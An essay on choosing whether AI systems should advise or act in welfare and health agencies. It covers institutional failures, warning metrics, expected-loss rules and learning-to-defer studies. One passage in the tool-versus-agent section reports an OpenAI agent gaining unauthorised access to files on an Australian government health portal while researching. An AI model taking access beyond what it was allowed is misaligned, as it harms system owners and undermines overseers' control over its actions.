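Hartzog and Silbey add that software lacks the courage to disobey. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he judged, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Petrov could stop the process by himself, but Australian staff who objected to Robodebt could not, and the scheme continued. An institution needs people who will object and a procedure that lets their objections stop the process.

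Their third premise is that AI isolates people, so colleagues lose trust in each other and practice in handling disagreement, both of which institutions need. They cite a survey of workers who received "workslop", AI output that creates work instead of saving it. About half saw the colleague who sent it as less creative (54%), less capable (50%) and less reliable (49%). The survey shows the effect of bad output, and a colleague who sent bad work done without AI might have made the same impression.

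In health and social services, the evidence on isolation is mixed. ARMMAN's system in India leads to phone calls between health workers and mothers, and a risk score seems to have improved child protection teams' discussions in Colorado, but Robodebt replaced conversations with a website. The effect depends on whether an organisation uses the time it saves to talk to people or to employ fewer staff.

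Even if all three premises are partly true, the phrase "a death sentence" is accurate only if the damage is unavoidable. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to use AI only where people remain clearly accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and it does not harm the agency's legitimacy. They reply that pressure to save money and time will weaken such safeguards. This does happen, as when Utah's medical licensing board learned of the prescription pilot only after it had begun. But it does not always happen, since Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check.

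In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus strongly supports Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wants "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey's criticism also covers predictive models and automated decisions. The worst cases in welfare mostly involved simple rules, so much of the danger seems to come from automating decisions at scale rather than from language models in particular.

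### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never specify what they are comparing AI with. According to the abstract of his reply in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to be comparing it with institutions as they ought to work, and real ones often fall well short. He thinks AI could ease some of the problems that institutions already have.

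Norway's welfare administration misread the law for more than two decades, and experienced staff, courts and appeals all failed to stop the errors. According to *The administrative architecture of a Norwegian social security scandal*, these errors led to about 70 wrongful criminal convictions and about 7,000 incorrect decisions to refuse, reduce or reclaim benefits. The case is not entirely free of technology, since the paper lists a growing emphasis on digitalisation among the changes that surrounded the scandal.

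People may also want the institution to change. *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021), an interview in Erasmus Magazine, explains that agencies adopted fixed procedures and decision trees to free citizens from depending on an official who could decide entirely at his own discretion who deserved help. A Dutch girl who got the same grant as her brother was better off without that discretion. Such a change counts against automation only if it caused harm that nobody had considered, such as leaving no one who could make an exception for her.

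In a review for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, Paul Horwitz finds Perlman's question reasonable but "somewhat beside the point". He thinks respect for institutional roles and rules was declining long before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He says the two sides talk past each other because Perlman wants to weigh harms and benefits case by case, while Hartzog and Silbey are in effect arguing for precaution, since they think the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes more sense when a system is harder to reverse, so how hard it is to reverse matters to both sides. An agency with 21 trained caseworkers can risk experiments that an agency with three can't.

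Another reply is that advisory tools also change how people work. The colonoscopy software only marked the screen, and Dutch grant officers still had formal responsibility when they pressed the button. The cycle of alerts and complications would occur even if a doctor signed every order. Keeping a system in an advisory role therefore does not prevent an institution from changing. The main advantage of an advisory role here is that the agency still employs people who see individual cases and can notice when something goes wrong.

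The evidence on cause and effect is the weakest part of the case against automation. The Dutch histories have no comparison agencies, and in both, the law changed along with the computers. The Polish study compares two periods that differed in workload. The mathematics of performative prediction is sound, but it can't show how often hospitals retrain models carelessly enough for the problem to arise. The evidence that automation leaves institutions unharmed is no better, because few agencies have looked for harm.

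### Signs an agency could measure

An agency could track how automation changes it by recording a few facts before it adopts a system and measuring them again each year. Most of these facts are cheap to collect, but nobody can reconstruct a missing baseline later.

| What might change | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Share of managers' targets that concern speed or savings | It rises while targets for clients' outcomes disappear |
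| Discretion | Share of cases in which someone departs from the standard result and gives a reason | It falls close to zero |
| Skill | Staff accuracy on a fixed type of case with the system off | It falls, or new staff do much worse than older staff did |
| Staffing | Files a day that staff could handle if the system stopped | It is far below the number that arrive |
| Evidence | Share of records showing whether the system prompted the action | It is too low to separate treated from untreated cases |
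| People served | Share of eligible people who apply, from an independent survey | It falls while the agency reports lower demand |
| Answerability | Days between the discovery of a faulty rule and its correction for everyone affected | It grows, or nobody knows who can change the rule |

A before-and-after comparison would have the same weakness as the Polish study. An agency with many offices can do better by introducing the system in a random half of them first. Suppose staff accuracy, tested with the system off, falls from 85% to 78% in the offices that have the system and from 84% to 82% in those still waiting for it. Accuracy fell by two points in the waiting offices, perhaps because experienced people retired, so the best estimate of the system's effect is a loss of five points. With only a few offices, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

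An agency can find out how hard it would be to stop using an automated system by switching it off in one office for a day and having staff process claims by hand. It would learn how many claims they completed, how many they got wrong, and which steps nobody remembered how to do. If the office can't get through the day, the agency already depends on the system, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

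## Deciding which role a system should have

An agency needs to choose whether a system will advise or act before it comes to depend on that system, because once it can't work for a day without the software, it no longer has the choice. The usual arguments for leaving decisions about health, money and children to people all have some force, but none shows that a person should make every decision. These arguments are that people judge unusual cases better, that someone must answer for the decision, that people deserve a hearing from another person, and that a system that advises can do less damage than one that acts.

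### Do people judge unusual cases better?

A hotline worker who sees that the same former partner made all five reports about a family has an advantage over a program that is given only the number of reports, because she has more information. A radiologist who has only the same X-ray as a program may be no better than the program at reading an unusual one.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who combine their own information with an AI's and forget that the two overlap. For example, a doctor notices a shadow on an X-ray, the software flags the same shadow, and she treats this as two pieces of evidence. In the model, if the overlap is severe, it is best to use the AI alone as soon as it is more accurate than the person. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be more accurate by some margin before it is best used alone, because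 its advice still helps the person. An agency can therefore test the argument for using the AI alone by listing what its staff know about a case that isn't in the software's data.

Someone who would judge a case better may still not bother. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a reviewer can accept the AI's recommendation or work out the case herself. If she weighs only her own costs and benefits, she accepts when:

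P(she is right) − P(AI is right) ≤ effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 82%. The reward and penalty together are worth 100 points to her, and reading the file takes effort she values at 10 points. The accuracy gap of 0.08 is smaller than 10/100, or 0.10, so she accepts the AI's answer even though her own would be more accurate on average. An agency that relies on her judgement has to give her enough time or reason to use it.

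### Who answers for the decision

Someone should be able to explain a decision, defend it and put it right. Requiring a signature doesn't guarantee this, because it can make a person responsible for a decision without giving them control over it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if a system asks for approval too often, people may start to approve without much thought. Requiring more signatures could therefore make each one a weaker check.

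*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers sign off. For instance, a care manager may choose freely among three packages on her screen, but the software has already ruled out the other 37.

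Accountability therefore has to extend to whoever chose the system, its options and its threshold. A director who publishes the error rate and can switch the system off may be more answerable for an automated decision than a clerk is for one she approved in 36 seconds. But the need for accountability does count against any system that nobody can explain, like the one that set care hours in Arkansas, because a director can't correct a decision if she can't find out what went wrong.

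### A hearing before the loss

A woman who is about to lose her benefits may want to put her case to a person, even if software would judge it just as accurately. A hearing can bring out facts missing from the records, and it shows her that her account matters. Software can do some of the fact-finding, as Doctronic's chatbot does, and some people would rather tell a machine something embarrassing than tell a person. It is harder to see how software could show her respect by listening, because that seems to require understanding what the loss would mean to her.

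The argument is weak when the agency approves a claim, because hardly anyone wants a hearing about a decision in their favour. It is strongest for adverse decisions, but only if the listener can change the result and the hearing comes soon enough. If it comes three months after the payments stop, the woman may already have lost her flat by the time she wins. An agency could let software find a possible overpayment and write to her about it, as long as the agency keeps paying her until she has had a chance to speak to someone who can drop the matter.

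### Tool AI and agent AI

The idea that an adviser can do less damage than an actor also appears in a long dispute about far more capable AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but has no goal to maximise. It shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

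The essayist Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves. If so, organisations will be tempted to replace tools with agents. This pressure exists on a small scale in health care, where software that renews a prescription saves more of a doctor's time than software that suggests a renewal. But Gwern's argument is mainly about what people will want to build, so Karnofsky could be right that tools are safer even if agents prove more popular. Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* whether a "Scientist AI", meant to explain the world rather than act in it, could be safer.

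Advice can do serious damage if the recipient can't check it, as with an app that recommends insulin doses. A system asked only for information may also act while gathering it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), although OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. An adviser is therefore safer than an actor when its access is limited and someone has the time and knowledge to reject its advice.

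### The cost of waiting for a person

Reserving a decision for a person can also do harm, often to people who never appear in the records. For example, most of the young people with diabetes whom clinics referred to an eye specialist never had the examination, so they could not benefit from the specialist's judgement.

Human judgement is also uneven. Suppose one officer approves 90% of a certain kind of application for home help and her colleague approves 70%. For at least 20 of every 100 applicants, the decision depends on which officer handles the application. Software would apply one standard to all of them, which is an advantage, although the standard may be wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

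A staff shortage changes what software should be compared with. If a service has 10,000 cases and clinicians can read 2,000, the alternative to software for the other 8,000 may be a long wait. But an agency can create this shortage by cutting staff, and then cite the queue as a reason to automate. It should have to work out the cost of hiring more people before it counts the delay in the software's favour.

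### A rule for each case

These considerations can be combined in a rule. Automate a case when:

*L*(system) < *L*(person with advice) + review cost + delay cost

Here *L* is the expected loss, the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The review cost is the value of the reviewer's time, and the delay cost is the harm done while the case waits.

Suppose a service has 10,000 cases, of which 7,000 are routine and 3,000 are hard. The system makes mistakes in 2% of routine cases and 15% of hard ones. Clinicians with advice make mistakes in 3% and 6%. If each mistake does £1,000 of harm and each review costs £15, the rule gives:

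| | System alone | Clinician's mistakes plus review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine case | £20 | £30 + £15 = £45 | System |
| Hard case | £150 | £60 + £15 = £75 | Clinician |
| Hard case, if waiting does £100 of harm | £150 | £60 + £15 + £100 = £175 | System |

The last row shows how delay can justify automating a case that the system handles badly. That justification depends on what automation is compared with, since a service that removed the delay would do better than either option in the row.

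The rule can favour a worse service if it is cheaper. If the system made mistakes in 4% of routine cases, its expected loss would be £40, still below £45. The rule would automate those cases even though patients would suffer 70 more mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) finds a similar result in simulations, where cost savings can improve the overall score even as incidents increase. An agency can guard against this by counting harm and money separately and setting a limit on harm that no saving can override.

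### Splitting the 10,000 cases

Leaving costs aside, the example produces these numbers of mistakes:

| Who decides | Routine cases | Hard cases | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 140 | 450 | 590 |
| Clinicians | 210 | 180 | 390 |
| System for routine cases, clinicians for hard ones | 140 | 180 | 320 |

The system is much worse than the clinicians overall, but using it for the routine cases still prevents 70 mistakes. This benefit depends on recognising which cases are hard. Each hard case wrongly sent to the system adds 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 expected mistakes, so the benefit disappears after 70 / 0.09 ≈ 778 such cases, or about 26% of the hard ones.

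The true limit may be lower, because the hard cases that the system fails to pass on are probably those that look routine. If it gets 25% of these wrong, only 368 of them, about 12%, are enough to cancel the advantage. Sending routine cases to clinicians by mistake matters much less. Every 100 such cases add one expected mistake and some work, so a system that is unsure should usually pass the case on.

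Sorting cases is even more valuable when staff are scarce. If clinicians can read only 2,000 cases, the service makes 410 mistakes when all of those are hard. Picking the 2,000 at random raises that to 550, which is hardly better than the system alone.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found a similar benefit with real photographs of the retina. The task was to decide which patients needed a specialist for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made mistakes in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in about 4%, but the best split between them reduced this to about 3.5%. Although the algorithm was better on average, doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images. Raghu and colleagues describe the task as choosing a set *S* of images for the algorithm and a set *T* for the doctors, so as to minimise:

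Σ *g*(*x*) over *S* + Σ *f*(*x*, *k*ₓ) over *T*, where the *k*ₓ add up to no more than *B*

Here *g*(*x*) is the algorithm's expected error on image *x*, *f*(*x*, *k*) is the doctors' error when *k* of them look at it, and *B* is the number of readings the doctors can do. Under this formula, doctors can use the time they save on easy images to give second opinions on hard ones. If second opinions cut the doctors' error rate on hard cases in the example from 6% to 5%, the total number of mistakes would fall from 320 to 290. A manager who used the saved time to cut staff would lose that benefit.

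Even a crude rule for dividing the images between doctors and the algorithm beat using either one for all of them. The rule gave doctors the images with the highest values of *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability of disease that the algorithm reports. This value is largest when *m* is 50% and close to zero when *m* is near 0% or 100%. Training separate models to predict where doctors and the algorithm would make mistakes worked better, and sorting by the actual error rates would have worked better still. The study used readings that doctors had already made, so it could not test how they would behave if software chose their cases.

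### Teaching software when to defer

Researchers call the task of training software to make this choice "learning to defer". Older methods passed on a case whenever the software's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of who received it. But there is little point in asking a person who is even less likely to know. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore compare the two. If asking the expert has a cost *c*, the best rule is to defer when:

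P(expert is right) − *c* ≥ P(software's best answer is right)

For a typical hard case in the example, the clinician is right 94% of the time and the software 85%, so the software should defer to the clinician unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh a gain of nine percentage points in accuracy.

The software can't observe these probabilities, so Mozannar and Sontag train it on past cases that have both a correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "ask the expert" to the list of answers it can give. For each case, the training process tries to minimise:

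−log *p*(correct answer) − *e* × log *p*(ask the expert)

Here *p* is the weight that the software puts on each option, and *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The software learns to favour the correct answer, and to favour asking the expert in cases like those the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this problem follows the best rule.

Training the software with the expert in mind can also change what it learns. Suppose clinicians never make mistakes with adults but often do with children. A simple model trained to do well on everyone may do poorly on both groups. If the model can defer adult cases to the clinicians, training can focus on the children.

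Their X-ray experiments used simulated experts. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. They tested ordinary deferral and a version with a third option, in which the radiologist sees the AI's answer.

| Who reads the X-ray | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
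| Radiologists who see the AI's answer | 92.3% |
| AI or radiologists alone, chosen by software | 92.0% |
| All three options, chosen by software | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral brought no improvement, while the three-option version brought a large one and passed 38% of cases to radiologists. The latter's 97.5% calls for caution because it was the best result from many combinations of models and data, and because Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of several radiologists, whereas a hospital at night may have only one. The winning model chose who should read each X-ray based only on the condition in question and, in some versions, the AI's answer, without using the X-ray itself. On two larger collections of X-rays, ordinary deferral helped, reaching 95.0% and 95.3%, compared with 91.0% and 94.0% for the best single arrangement. The three-option version still did best, at 98.8% and 96.9%,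 this time with models that also used the X-rays. In these tests, Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a different conclusion about guidance in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's prediction, but showing them the prediction added almost nothing. Fact-checking and radiology are different tasks, so both results could hold. In both studies, a good system depends mostly on choosing whether the AI or a person decides each case.

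Software can also ask for missing information before it hands a case to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on this three-way choice with invented patients. Asking can save a clinician's time if one more blood test would settle the case, but useless questions prolong the wait. The paper has no clinically validated standard for when a model should defer, so it can't establish whether frequent deferral is appropriate caution or unnecessary work.

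### When the software says "you decide"

Calculations like these usually assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as she would if there were no software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each read nine cases of severe breathing difficulty and chose among treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases involved no AI. For the other six, one group saw all of an AI's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld some predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and told the clinician that the model deferred to her.

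| On the conditions with those predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatment increased by about 13 percentage points among those who had never used such software and 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

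The patients were descriptions on a screen, so the effect may be different in a ward. But failing to give a needed treatment for one of these conditions can be worse than giving an unnecessary one. In the 10,000-case example, the split would lose all its advantage if clinicians' error rate on deferred cases rose from 6% to 8.3%. A service should therefore measure how well clinicians do on cases the software passes to them, not how well they did before it was introduced.

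Fatigue could have the same effect, since a clinician who used to see seven routine cases in every ten would now see only hard ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allow for changes in a person's accuracy over time. Software built this way might pass a borderline case to a clinician at nine in the morning but not at the end of her shift. This can be more accurate, but an agency could use it to avoid giving tired staff a rest.

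### How authority affects effort

People may also work less hard on a case if they don't expect to decide it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this with a model in four steps:

1. An organisation gives either a person or an AI the final decision.
2. The person chooses how much effort to put into finding a good option. More effort gives her a better chance of finding one.
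3. Whichever of the two does not have the final decision reports what it has found.
4. The one with authority chooses its own preferred option, or takes the other's suggestion if it has found nothing.

Let *E* be the AI's chance of finding a good option, and β the value to the person of the AI's choice compared with her own. Under a simple assumption about the burden of effort, she finds a good option with probability 1 − *E*β if she has authority and 1 − *E* if the AI does. Because β is at most 1, she never works harder under the AI's authority. Her effort also falls as the AI improves, because the AI is more likely to find a good option without her.

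Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time and β is 0.5. The AI's choice is worth 1 to the organisation and the person's is worth 0.9.

| Arrangement | Chance that she finds a good option | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Person has authority | 70% | 0.81 |
| AI has authority | 40% | 0.74 |
| No AI | 100% | 0.90 |

Here the organisation would do best with no AI, because a mediocre one gives the person a reason to relax. If her choice were worth only 0.7, giving the AI authority would be the best of the three options. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, because it keeps people alert.

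The model isn't based on data, and a nurse who cares about her patients won't always find a good option when she works without software. But Agarwal and colleagues report that people in the fact-checking experiment did reduce their effort when the AI was confident, even though they still had the final decision. Leaving authority with people therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

### What the count of mistakes leaves out

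The split results in 320 mistakes and clinicians alone make 390, but these totals count all mistakes equally. Suppose that in routine cases, the clinicians' 210 mistakes are 180 needless tests and 30 missed illnesses, while the system's 140 are 80 needless tests and 60 missed illnesses. If a missed illness is ten times as bad as a needless test, the clinicians' mistakes are equivalent to 480 needless tests and the system's to 680.

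Raghu and colleagues' method lets an organisation count each mistake by the algorithm as λ times as bad as one by a person, for example because it is harder to discover and correct. In the 10,000-case example, the split stops being better when λ reaches 1.5. But a high λ doesn't necessarily rule out automation. Sorting the retinal photographs identified a group, 44% of the images, on which the algorithm made no mistakes. An organisation that considered the algorithm's mistakes ten times as bad as a person's could still let it handle images like those, though it might make mistakes on future ones.

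Appeals can also erase or reverse the split's advantage without changing its accuracy. If people get 40% of clinicians' mistakes corrected but only 10% of the system's, 234 mistakes remain under the split, the same number as when clinicians decide everything.

The error rates are also averages, so they don't show the risk that one fault makes thousands of routine decisions wrong at the same time. They also describe clinicians who learned their skills on all 10,000 cases, not successors who might see only the 3,000 hard ones.

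### Moving from advice to action, and back

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) assigns AI an autonomous, assistive or adversarial role according to a task's risk and complexity. In an adversarial role, the AI challenges a person's judgement, much as AI Consult did in Kenya when it showed a red alert. Risk and complexity are a sensible start, but a service also needs to know how long people would wait for a human decision, whether the system can recognise hard cases, and who could take over if it failed.

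The loss rule and the moral arguments together suggest these conditions:

| | Before the system acts | Return to advice if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It does less harm than people with advice, by more than chance could explain | An audit finds more mistakes than an agreed limit |
| Sorting | Independent readers find few hard cases among those it would keep | The share of hard cases nears the point where the benefit disappears |
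| Correction | Its mistakes are mild, or the service can correct them before they do damage | People can't get mistakes corrected in time |
| Hearing | An adverse decision waits until the person can speak to someone who can change it | The hearings become a formality |
| Control | A named official can explain the system and stop it | Nobody can explain a decision, or the supplier changes the system without new tests |
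| Staff | Enough trained people remain to take the cases back | Their number or skill falls too low |

Showing that the first condition is met takes many cases. If the system gets 20 of 1,000 routine cases wrong and clinicians get 30 of another 1,000 wrong, the difference is one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. With 7,000 cases each and the same error rates, it narrows to between 0.5 and 1.5. A service can collect these results while the system only advises, and then begin a staged release.

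The service should also decide in advance what would make it return the system to an advisory role, because once the staff have gone and the savings are in the budget, managers will find reasons to carry on. Suppose people check 500 automated cases a month and the service expects 10 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. It could agree to return to advice if they find 17 or more. That would happen by chance in about one month in 40 if the error rate were still 2%, and in about four months in five if it had doubled to 4%. One case of serious harm may be enough to stop the system while someone investigates.

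Switching a system from acting back to advising is usually the cautious choice, but it isn't safe if a case can't wait for a person. An insulin pump needs preset doses to fall back on, and a benefit agency that stops trusting its software needs to keep paying people until a caseworker has read their files.
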